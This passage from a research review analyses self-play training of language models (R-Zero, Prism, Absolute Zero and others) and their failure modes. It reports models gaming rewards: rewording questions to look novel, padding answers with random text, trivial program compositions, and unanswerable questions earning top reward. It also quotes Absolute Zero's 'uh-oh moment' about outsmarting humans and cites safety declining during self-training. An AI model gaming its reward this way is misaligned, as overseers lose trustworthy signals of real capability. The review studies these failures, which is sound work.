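$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[m_{\max} - 0.5]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[m_{\text{mean}} - 0.25]_+$$

where $m_{\max}$ is its similarity to the closest remembered question, $m_{\text{mean}}$ is its average similarity to all of them, and $[x]_+$ means *x* or zero, whichever is larger. The first term discourages copying one old question, and the second discourages adding to an already crowded area. If the two similarities are 0.9 and 0.45, the penalty is 0.3. The uncertainty reward in this version peaks at 0.5, so the question loses more than half of its possible reward. The solver also practises on a mix that includes 30% old questions, to keep it from forgetting them.

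With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse improved in each of five rounds and reached a mathematics average of 52.6. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, about the same as the untrained model's score. R-Diverse was 1.6 points ahead after three rounds, so most of its final lead comes from avoiding R-Zero's decline.

R-Diverse still labels its questions by majority vote, yet it kept improving, which is good evidence that narrow questions contribute to the decline. Wrong labels could still matter, because more varied questions may also scatter the label errors and make them less harmful.

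Removing the whole memory component, including the replay of old questions, lowered performance by 3.0 points. Removing the program comparison lowered it by 2.1, which still left the system above R-Zero's peak. Remembering old questions therefore seems at least as important as recognizing when questions differ only in wording, although Li and colleagues give no error bars for these drops.

A question can be new and still be flawed. The paper illustrates how questions became more sophisticated with a fifth-round example about "super-divisible" numbers. A number *n* qualifies if φ(*n*), a standard function in number theory, leaves a prime remainder when divided by each divisor of *n*. No such number exists, because 1 divides every number and always leaves remainder 0, which is not prime. A novelty measure can't detect this flaw, and the solver's answers to an impossible question could easily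 be split enough for the question to earn a high reward.

### Covering a fixed map of topics

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, uses the term "curriculum collapse" for the proposer's drift towards a narrow range of problems. To measure it, Mishra embedded about 12,500 problems from MATH and sorted them into 128 clusters before training, then assigned each generated question to the nearest cluster.

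| Proposer | Clusters with any questions | Share of questions in the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

R-Zero's training made the proposer's questions less varied than those of the model it started from. A single cluster of 951 questions dominated its output, and nearly all of them were about when one polynomial divides another. One of the printed examples has no answer. It asks for the smallest *n* such that $x^n + 1$ is divisible by $x^2 + x + 1$, but the roots of $x^2 + x + 1$ are cube roots of 1, and no power of them equals −1.

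Mishra's system, Prism, rewards questions from clusters that the proposer has rarely visited. If *p* is the share of the solver's answers that match the majority, a question with *p* between 0.5 and 0.9 earns

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{|p - 0.75|}{0.4}\right)\left(1 + 5e^{-n_c/\bar n}\right)$$

and any other question earns nothing. Here $n_c$ is a running count of questions in the same cluster and $\bar n$ is the average count over all clusters. The counts carry over between rounds, so returning to an old theme earns less.

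Because the reward multiplies difficulty by novelty, a question outside the difficulty range gets no credit for novelty, but within that range novelty can outweigh difficulty. At the ideal agreement of 0.75, a question earns 6 in an empty cluster, 2.8 in a typical one and 1.03 in a cluster with five times the average count. A question with *p* = 0.5 in an empty cluster earns 2.25, more than twice the reward for an ideally difficult question in the crowded cluster.

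Prism also restarts the proposer from the latest solver at the start of each round, which discards the habits the previous proposer learned.

Prism scored highest on six of seven mathematics tests, beating R-Zero by 4.0 points on AMC, a set of high-school contest problems, and by 3.7 on Minerva. Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as coming from a rerun under identical conditions, but they are probably published scores. Their average, 49.93, is exactly the figure in Huang and colleagues' main table, and five of the seven match Li and colleagues' R-Zero scores to two decimal places. If R-Zero was not rerun, other differences in training could explain part of Prism's gain.

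The ablation used only MATH-500, a 500-problem test. R-Zero scored 79.6%. Adding the coverage reward gave 80.5%, restarting the proposer gave 79.1%, and doing both gave 81.0%. The full improvement is about seven problems. Mishra also varied the weight on coverage, which is 5 in the formula above. Weights of 1, 3, 5 and 8 gave 78.3%, 79.8%, 81.0% and 78.8%. A weight of 1 did worse than no coverage reward, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise.

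A difference in how questions are filtered could also have contributed to Prism's higher scores. R-Zero trains on questions with 30% to 70% agreement, while Prism uses 50% to 90%, which should mean fewer wrong labels. The ablation doesn't test this change separately. Prism's own measure gives good evidence that its coverage is much wider, but the evidence that coverage caused the higher scores is weak.

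### Gaming the new measures

Both replacement measures look open to gaming. Prism embeds the text of the question, so a new setting might move a problem to another cluster without changing its solution. Putting the hens and goats in a triangular pen, for example, could move the question's embedding closer to those of geometry questions. A new setting should have less effect on R-Diverse's programs, but an extra instruction, such as giving the remainder after division by 7, would change the program while adding little to learn.

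Neither paper tested for such tricks, and both rely heavily on the measure they rewarded. Mishra acknowledges this and suggests checking with other embedding models. One of Mishra's five examples of Prism's variety is the "MATHEMATICS" vowel question, in almost the same words as Li and colleagues' duplicates. This shows that wide coverage needn't mean original questions, though one familiar exercise doesn't show that Prism repeats itself.

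Li and colleagues' GPT-4o check is more independent. With R-Diverse, the share of new questions that counted as duplicates under its strict standard fell from 59% to 53%, even as the stock of earlier questions grew. But the embedding used in the reward was also used to select which earlier questions GPT-4o saw, so the check would tend to miss duplicates that the embedding missed.

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from models rewarded for varied answers instead of varied questions. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model to recommend cities to visit. When they rewarded the average distance between the embeddings of its answers, two cities dominated, because two groups that are far apart are enough to make the average large. Rewarding a measure that penalised this clustering produced a wider range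 of cities. When another experiment rewarded both correctness and variety, the model answered correctly, then added random text to make its responses look different.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding diversity in all responses, or only in wrong ones, made responses much longer and hurt test performance. Rewarding it only in correct responses limited the problem. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) similarly gives credit for diversity only when a response passes a quality threshold. R-Diverse and Prism test a question's quality less directly, by whether the solver's answers agree with each other, which can't reliably distinguish a hard question from a broken one.

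A related failure appears in R-Zero's questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variety of two-word sequences in them. The score fell from 35 to below 20 during the first 50 training steps, then recovered only as the questions became much longer. Longer text naturally contains more distinct word pairs, so the recovery was not evidence of new ideas.

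Another approach is to restrict the proposer without giving it a diversity score to raise. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) randomly blocked part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch of a slightly modified R-Zero. Without this restriction, the range of questions narrowed mostly between the first and second rounds, and standard measures of wording did not detect it. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the 8B solver's average over six tests from 39.4 to 43.8 but lowered the 4B solver's from 38.3 to 36.5. Blocking 15% raised the 4B solver's average to 39.3.

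The method avoids giving the proposer one target to game, but the proposer can still restate an old problem in the remaining words. The 8B model's 4.4-point gain is also uncertain, because AMC accounts for 1.8 of those points and the unrestricted system's AMC score has a standard error of 7.7 points.

### Adding human examples and documents

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists the loss of task diversity as an open problem in subjects where no program can check the answers. It notes that diversity can fall when a model samples outputs to which it already assigns high probability, with no outside correction. R-Few, SPICE and DARC each supply some outside material.

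R-Few, Yu and colleagues' modification of R-Zero, puts zero to five human-written questions in the proposer's prompt, drawn from a pool of roughly 2,300 or 11,600. The solver trains on both human and generated questions, filtered to keep those of medium difficulty. Question length and word variety stayed stable, so the examples seem to have prevented the drift toward longer questions.

The proposer can still imitate its examples too closely, much as a theorem-writing model can return copies of a seed theorem. R-Few keeps R-Zero's wording penalty and majority-vote labels for generated questions. When the pool of examples came from one subject, the solver tended to improve most in that subject.

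Leaving the proposer untrained lowered the 8B model's mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0, according to the R-Few paper's table, though its text gives a drop of 1.9 points. Removing the difficulty filter lowered the average to 69.1. No experiment removed the human questions from the proposer's prompt while keeping them in the solver's training, so some of R-Few's advantage may come from training the solver on thousands of labelled human questions.

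*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a passage from one of 20,000 documents. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. New passages supply new subject matter, and because the solver's votes no longer determine the answer key, a popular mistake can't directly become the label.

A question counts as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it. Nothing checks that the passage supports the answer, that the question has only one answer, or that it needs the intended reasoning. The paper's example of a sophisticated question from late in training doesn't need the intended reasoning. It describes an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and asks for the distance from the planet to the star. The solver is supposed to compare the sizes and distances, but the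 correct option is 149,600,000 km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a solver that recognises the number can choose it without doing the geometry.

The 4B model averaged 43.9 over eleven tests when trained with documents and 40.7 without them. The type of document strongly affected what the model learned. With mathematical documents alone, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with general documents alone.

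Liu and colleagues also compared ways of rewarding the proposer. Their own formula, which peaks at a solve rate of one half, gave an average score of 44.9, R-Zero's gave 43.6 and Absolute Zero's gave 40.7. However, all eleven Absolute Zero scores are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the full Absolute Zero system, which trains on code, so they probably don't test the reward formula alone.

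**DARC** (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) trains the proposer and the solver separately. The proposer first learns to write questions from documents at target solve rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A question earns −1 if a judging model finds that it isn't grounded in the document. Otherwise it earns $1 - |D - \tau|$, where *D* is a fixed solver's solve rate and τ is the target. The frozen proposer then writes up to 60,000 questions, and the solver trains on them from easy to hard.

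Freezing the proposer stops it from adapting to each new weakness in the solver. This can be useful because, as Fan and colleagues point out, an update that suits the current solver can be wrong for the next one. In their rerun of R-Zero, the fourth round's questions were easier than the third's for every solver they tested, and the fifth round's were harder again. DARC's difficulty levels were more stable. The easy questions were also easiest for several other models, and the hard ones hardest, so the levels reflect more than one solver's strengths and weaknesses.

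The proposer can still exploit the fixed solver and the judge during its own training. A mislabelled question can look suitably hard, and the judge checks only for grounding. The proposer can also repeat itself. In the paper's case study, the easy, medium and hard questions about one document on network monitoring all depend on the same point, that routers should share the monitoring load.

DARC's labels come from a majority vote by a copy of the solver that can read the document. Access to the document gives this copy only a small advantage. When the 4B model's results with and without the document differed, the version with the document did better only 50.9% of the time. For documents longer than about 5,000 tokens, the figure was 39.2%, so the document hurt more often than it helped.

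Fan and colleagues compared the methods on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. They reran SPICE with DARC's documents and took the R-Zero and R-Few scores from Yu and colleagues.

| Method | Outside material | 4B average | 8B average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | none | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, smaller pool | about 2,300 human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
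| SPICE, rerun | 20,000 documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| DARC | 20,000 documents | 52.2 | 56.3 |

All three methods beat R-Zero, but their order is less certain. SPICE's original scores on the same nine tests average 51.4 and 55.4, and rerunning SPICE changed these averages by about as much as some of the gaps between methods.

DARC's ablations suggest that the trained proposer accounts for little of the gain. The 4B model's mathematics average rose from 53.1 to 66.7 with the full system. It reached 65.5 when an off-the-shelf model wrote the questions, and 65.0 when the labels came from votes without the document. Ordinary next-word training on the same documents, with no questions, brought it to 62.9.

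## Code questions checked by running the program: Absolute Zero and the filter experiment

Programming questions can avoid the need for majority voting. If a question asks what a program returns, a computer can run the program and record the answer, so a popular mistake can't become the answer key. Absolute Zero builds its whole training loop on this idea. A later experiment by Pu and colleagues tests what keeps a similar loop stable.

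### How Absolute Zero writes and checks tasks

Every task combines a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. Suppose a program returns the second-smallest number in a list, so that the input [4, 9, 2] gives the output 4. There are three ways to turn this into a task:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
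- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. Any input that works counts, so [1, 4, 7] is as good as the original.
- **Induction.** The solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Its program must also work on examples it hasn't seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier tasks and writes a different program with one input. Python runs the program to get the output. For induction, the proposer takes a program from the pool and writes ten new inputs and a description. The process starts from one program that returns its input unchanged.

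A new program must pass three checks. It has to run and return something, it can't use certain modules (such as those for random numbers or the clock), and it has to return the same value when called twice. Every task that passes enters the pool, whatever its solve rate. Zhao and colleagues estimate the solve rate, *s*, from eight attempts and use it only to reward the proposer. The reward is 1 − *s*, so a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, but one that it never gets right earns 0. A proposal that fails the checks stays out of the pool and earns −1.

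The repeat check can miss programs whose output changes between Python sessions, because the published code calls the function twice within one Python process. Python picks a random seed for ordering text in sets when it starts, and keeps that seed until it exits. A program that turns the set {"red", "green", "blue"} into a list will give the same order on both calls, even though the order may change the next time Python starts. The solver can't work out the order from the program. If its guesses spread evenly over the six possible orders, it will match the recorded one a sixth of the time. The proposer would then earn about 0.60 on average, compared with 0.50 for a deterministic program that the solver gets right half the time.

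### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one general and one specialised in code, and tested both on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table compares them with models that other groups trained on human-written questions.

| Starting model | Training | Human questions | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
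| General | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coding | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Coding | AceCoder, rule-based | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher overall than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best model trained on human questions, but the two started from different models. When both started from the same general model, Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points lower. Its large gains in mathematics are still impressive because it trained only on programs.

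Larger coding models gained more. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion model 10.2 and the 14-billion model 13.2. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on human-written mathematics problems.

Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general model's overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell to 43.8 when they stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks, and to 43.3 when they used only deduction tasks. These are single results without error bars, but they resemble R-Zero's, where keeping the questions varied also mattered more than the reward for difficulty. Most of Absolute Zero's gain seems to come from practice on varied programs with reliable answers, rather than from learning to choose them.

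The proposer also found a shortcut. To make tasks harder, Zhao and colleagues asked it to build new programs out of earlier ones, for example by applying a new function *f* to the result of an old function *g*. The proposer often wrote an *f* that just returned *g*(*x*). Such a program runs, gives the same output twice and uses the required function, but it is no harder than the old one. Zhao and colleagues found no significant benefit from combining programs and dropped the method.

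### The "uh-oh moment"

After 132 training steps, Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the proposer, called in its written reasoning for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function". The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying passages from this model and conclude that such systems still need oversight.

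The proposer is prompted to write a difficult problem for an "I.Q. test", and its reward rises when the solver fails, so the passage may be restating the assignment in exaggerated form. One printed example isn't enough to tell how common such reasoning was or whether it affected anything else the model did.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the released Absolute Zero models more systematically. The 7B and 14B models gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests than the models they started from, and the coding versions refused fewer requests for risky code. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually. This is better evidence of a problem than the quoted passage, but tracking a model through training can't show whether safety fell because the model wrote its own tasks or because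 it trained for a long time on programming tasks of any kind.

### Separating the gate from the reward

Absolute Zero changes several things at once, so its results can't show which part keeps training stable. Pu and colleagues varied the parts separately. They used one 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in both roles and trained it on deduction tasks for up to 700 steps. They changed three settings:

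- **The gate.** When it is on, a program enters the pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any proposal in a readable format enters.
- **The solver's reward.** The *grounded* reward is 1 for matching the output that Python recorded and 0 otherwise. The *self-consistency* reward ignores Python. The solver answers 16 times, and each answer earns the share of the 16 that agree with it.
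- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solve rate over eight new attempts. The grounded version compares those attempts with Python's output. The ungrounded version compares them with the output that the proposer itself claimed.

The self-consistency reward works much like a majority vote. If ten of sixteen answers are 12 and the other six are 18, each 12 gets a reward of 0.625 and each 18 gets 0.375. GRPO rescales these rewards to advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29, the same as it would produce from majority-vote grading.

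Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), MUL(x, y)) means "if *x* is greater than *y*, subtract *y* from *x*; otherwise multiply them". With *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, the result is 15. Every valid expression gives exactly one integer, and the model has not seen the language before. The gate for this task rejects an expression that fails on any of 25 test inputs, for instance by dividing by zero.

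They ran seven of the eight possible combinations. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on the coding task and 0.53 on the small language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Coding accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
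| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Accuracy on the coding task depended heavily on the gate. With the gate, even the self-consistency reward brought accuracy to 0.67, only four points below the grounded reward, while no combination without the gate scored above 0.007. Tests of predicting inputs and writing code showed the same pattern.

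The results in the small language are less uniform. Without the gate, the model collapsed under the self-consistency reward but stayed near its starting accuracy under the grounded one. The test has only 150 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points, and even the gains with the gate are modest. The contrast suggests the coding runs failed in two different ways.

### Agreement on wrong answers

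A solver with the self-consistency reward can earn full marks by giving the same wrong answer every time. Pu and colleagues detect this with what they call the intrinsic-grounded gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average self-consistency reward} - \text{share of answers that match Python's output}$$

If all 16 answers are 0 and the correct output is 7, the reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the gap is 1. If all 16 are correct, the gap is 0. If 12 are correct and the other four all differ from one another, the average reward is 0.58 and the accuracy is 0.75, so the gap is slightly negative. A large positive gap means the solver's answers agree far more often than they are right.

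Without the gate, the gap on the coding task reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver almost always agreed with itself but was almost never right. When the gate was on and neither role's reward used Python's output, the gap stayed near zero.

Checking the questions prevents agreement on wrong answers even though the reward never uses the correct answer. This is probably because many careful attempts at a sound program trace the code correctly and reach the same output, which gives the right answer an early advantage. A broken program has no such common answer, so the easiest way to agree is to give a stock reply. Because one set of weights handles every task, that habit can spread to sound programs. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, corrupted tasks earned more reward than clean ones, so the reward reinforced the bad data.

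This is the same failure as majority-vote collapse, which Shafayat and colleagues saw on sound, human-written questions after several hundred steps. Filtering questions for quality therefore can't guarantee that a self-consistency reward will stay safe indefinitely. Training stopped at 700 steps, which may have been too early to see a slower collapse.

### Programs without a definite answer

Although the grounded reward uses the true answer, without the gate it failed on the coding task too. Pu and colleagues found that the proposer filled the pool with programs whose printed output depended on the order of items in a set, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Another run of such a program could give a different output from the one Python recorded, so the solver is scored on something it can't predict.

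Results from the small language support this explanation. Its expressions can't have ambiguous outputs, and the solver with a grounded reward did not collapse there without the gate.

But ambiguity alone doesn't explain why coding accuracy fell from 0.14 to less than 0.01. A reward that carries no information should leave accuracy roughly where it began, so something probably pushed the solver towards wrong answers.

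One candidate is programs that crash, which can enter the pool when the gate is off. Pu and colleagues' formal description defines a correct output only for programs that run. If the system recorded an error message or a blank as the answer for programs that crash, the solver could have earned rewards by predicting that answer for every question.

The proposer's reward may have added to the problem. As printed, its formula has no exception for tasks the solver never gets right, so a program whose output the solver can never predict earns the maximum reward of 1. Absolute Zero gives such tasks a reward of 0. Pu and colleagues did not test either possibility separately.

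### Why a truthful proposer can speed up the collapse

With the gate off and the self-consistency reward in use, the solver's coding accuracy collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used Python's output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In their account, a proposer scored against real outputs concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, and the solver's answers agree more easily on these than on malformed ones. Since the solver's reward depends on agreement, not accuracy, cleaner tasks lead it to a false consensus sooner.

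The proposer's access to the truth doesn't help because the solver sees only the program and the input, and its reward depends only on its other answers. Turning the gate on removes the problem, and the same pair of rewards then gives 0.67.

The faster collapse was observed, but the explanation for it is less certain. Under that explanation, clean programs lead to false agreement fastest, yet a pool of clean programs also protected the solver when the gate was on. The results from the small language don't clearly support the explanation either. There, final accuracy was 0.38 with the grounded proposer and 0.18 with the ungrounded one, so access to the truth went with less damage. Final accuracy doesn't measure the speed of collapse, but if the paradox were general, it should be easier to see in this controlled version of the task.

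### Letting some bad programs through

Pu and colleagues also tested letting each program that failed the check through the gate with probability ε, which they call the leak rate. They tried seven values of ε from 0 to 1, using the combination in which neither reward relies on Python's output.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap on training tasks between the solver's agreement with itself and its actual correctness rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the coding test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%. The gap therefore widened sharply at a much lower leak rate than the one at which test accuracy collapsed.

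A second score, averaged over several kinds of task, did not reveal the collapse when compared only with its starting value. At a leak rate of 40%, it was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 measured before training. With the strict gate it reached 0.619, so almost all of the possible gain was lost at the 40% leak rate.

The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and how many proposals are bad. If half of the proposals are bad, a 5% leak makes about 5% of admitted tasks bad. If nine in ten are bad, the same leak makes 31% of admitted tasks bad. The same filter can therefore become much less protective as the proposer gets worse.

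To test whether a leak is harmless once the solver is well trained, Pu and colleagues used a strict gate for 150 steps and then switched to a 5% leak. Accuracy matched the strictly gated run until step 400, then fell to 0.420 at step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict gate. At step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686. This is odd because a 5% leak from the start had barely lowered accuracy. A late leak may be more harmful, or single runs may vary a lot. If runs do vary that much, the exact position of the threshold between 20% and 40% is also uncertain.

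### Why fixed questions tolerate more noise

Studies of training on fixed questions often find that imperfect checking does limited harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a simple condition for when learning should work. Let TPR be the chance that the evaluator rewards a correct answer, and FPR the chance that it rewards a wrong one. The difference, *J* = TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's index. In their simplified model of GRPO, the share *p* of wrong answers to a question changes as

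$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of *J* sets the direction. If correct answers earn rewards more often than wrong ones, wrong answers become rarer. If *J* is negative, they take over.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the evaluator's verdicts. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy.

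| *J* | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The results change direction close to where the model predicts. Rad and colleagues also argue that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up, as long as *J* is positive. The experiment can't confirm this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

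Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, inverted the test results for a whole group of answers at once, which reverses every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability *q*, the noise rate, the average advantage is (1 − 2*q*) times the correct one, so 60% of the signal remains at 20% noise. An 8-billion-parameter model's score stayed within one point of its noise-free score of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The test had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

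In both experiments the noise was random, so the model couldn't learn to exploit it. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the test results with verdicts from a 4-billion-parameter judge model, the judge's scores rose while true performance peaked at 0.704 and then fell. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied evaluators that consistently misjudge answers with a particular property, and found that training could slow, stall or collapse depending on the type of error. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained with 50% noisy labels showed signs of collapse on AIME problems after 400 steps. Five newer training algorithms did no better than GRPO.

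Pu and colleagues compare their leak experiment with Rad and colleagues' condition. They treat the gate as the evaluator, which gives *J* = 1 − ε. At a leak rate of 40%, *J* is positive, yet the solver collapsed. They conclude that training on self-proposed tasks tolerates less noise because bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next.

That feedback is plausible, but the comparison mixes two kinds of error. Rad and colleagues' *J* measures mistakes in scoring answers, while ε measures mistakes in admitting questions. In the leak experiment, the solver's reward came from agreement among its answers. If ten of its 16 answers share a mistake and six are correct, each wrong answer gets a reward of 0.625 and each correct one gets 0.375. Because wrong answers get the higher reward, Rad and colleagues' condition also predicts failure. Isolating the effect of feedback would require giving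 a solver the same leaky mixture of tasks while keeping the proposer fixed.

### Running out of new programs

A strict gate prevented collapse in these runs but did not keep accuracy rising indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, or about one new task per step from eight proposer prompts with 16 proposals each. In the fully grounded run, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps, rose more slowly until about step 440 as the solver practised on old tasks, and then stopped improving.

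The share of proposals the gate admitted stayed flat up to a leak rate of 20% and rose only once training had collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of admitted tasks to a requirement that tasks suit the solver's level, not to the execution check. Their formal definition of the gate doesn't include this requirement, so the pool may have been more selective than the on-off comparison suggests. They recommend adding outside tasks from time to time, much as R-Few adds human questions.

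The shortage might also have helped stability, since He and colleagues found that majority voting stayed stable on small sets of fixed problems but not on large ones.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter prevents collapse under every reward they tested, and that no reward prevents it without the filter. Their coding results strongly support this for the settings they used, because the differences are far too large to be ordinary noise, even with one reported result per combination. But the evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, one type of coding task and runs of at most 700 steps.

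In the small language, a grounded solver stayed near its starting accuracy without a gate because every valid expression had one definite answer. Pu and colleagues accept this and describe the language itself as an implicit gate. The claim therefore narrows to a requirement that questions have definite answers, and a filter is one way to meet it.

The experiment also covers only a few rewards, and leaves out the confidence penalties and other corrections that Pu and colleagues criticise as treating a symptom. More importantly, their formula for the proposer's reward has no penalty for invalid programs. Absolute Zero deducts a point for them, using the same checks that control its gate. A proposer with that penalty might learn to avoid broken programs even if the gate were open. The results show that information about whether a program is valid is essential, but until someone tests this penalty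 with the gate open, they don't show that the information has to act through a filter.

Most subjects have no check as reliable as running a program. R-Zero filters its questions by how often the solver's answers agree with each other, and its performance still declined. Even a perfect execution check doesn't identify which questions are useful. A program that only returns *g*(*x*) passes every time, and theorem-proving systems have the same problem with statements that are correct but not worth proving.

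## When the proposer also supplies the answer key or the tests

In Absolute Zero, Python computes the answer to every question, but this isn't possible for most tasks. A program can't compute which architect designed a castle, or which of a customer's orders a shop assistant should have exchanged. For such tasks, the proposer often has to supply the answer key or write the tests that determine whether an attempt succeeds.

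Supplying the answer key or the tests gives the proposer a new way to earn rewards. If it is rewarded for hard questions, it is rewarded whenever the solver fails, even if the solver fails because the key is wrong, the question leaves out a necessary fact, or a test rejects correct work.

### What a faulty question earns

Suppose the proposer earns 1 − *s* and the solver makes eight attempts. If no attempt can match the key, the question earns 1, the highest possible reward, unless total failure earns nothing, as in Absolute Zero. With that exception, if each attempt matches the key with probability *q*, the expected reward is

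$$1 - q - (1-q)^8$$

where the last term takes back the payment for questions with no successes.

| Chance of matching the key, *q* | Expected reward, 1 − *s* | Expected reward if total failure earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Lucky matches are still rewarded, and the expected reward now peaks when *q* is about a quarter. If the solver guesses evenly, a four-option multiple-choice question with an arbitrary key is almost exactly at that peak, so it earns a higher expected reward than a sound question of medium difficulty.

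### Checking a question against its sources

In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained search agents, which are models that query a search engine several times before answering. One model both proposes the questions and answers them. As proposer, it starts from a known answer, drawn from 50,000 answers in public datasets, and searches for facts that lead to it. For the answer "Castle Drogo", it looked up the castle's architect, Edwin Lutyens, and then a garden he had created with Gertrude Jekyll. It then asked which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who had worked with Jekyll on that garden.

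A proposer that starts from a real answer may still write a question that doesn't lead to it. Simple rules first reject questions that are very short, contain the answer, or were written without a search. A model then tries to answer the question using the documents that the proposer retrieved, without searching for more. If it gives the intended answer, the question enters training. By default, a separate 32-billion-parameter model does this check, even when the model in training has only 7 billion parameters.

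The solver then makes five attempts with the search engine but without those documents, and the proposer earns 1 − *s*. The formula has no exception for questions the solver never gets right, so only the filters can keep out unanswerable questions.

Lu and colleagues tested the document check on a 7-billion-parameter model, using three sets of general questions and four sets of "multi-hop" questions, which require linking several facts. They also tried mixing in unrelated documents.

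| Training | General questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with the proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with 1 unrelated document added | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with 4 unrelated documents added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with 7 unrelated documents added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Training achieved almost nothing without the check. Adding the check raised the score on general questions by nine points, far more than sampling error in the tests could explain. The evidence for including unrelated documents is weaker. The multi-hop scores go down, up and down again as the number of unrelated documents grows, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. Lu and colleagues also chose to use four documents by comparing scores on these same tests, which favours that setting.

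There is still a good reason to add the unrelated documents. A proposer that had retrieved five biographies could ask, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The checking model could answer by comparing the five dates, but the solver would not know which people the question meant. If an unrelated document mentions someone born earlier, the checking model may give a different answer, and the question fails.

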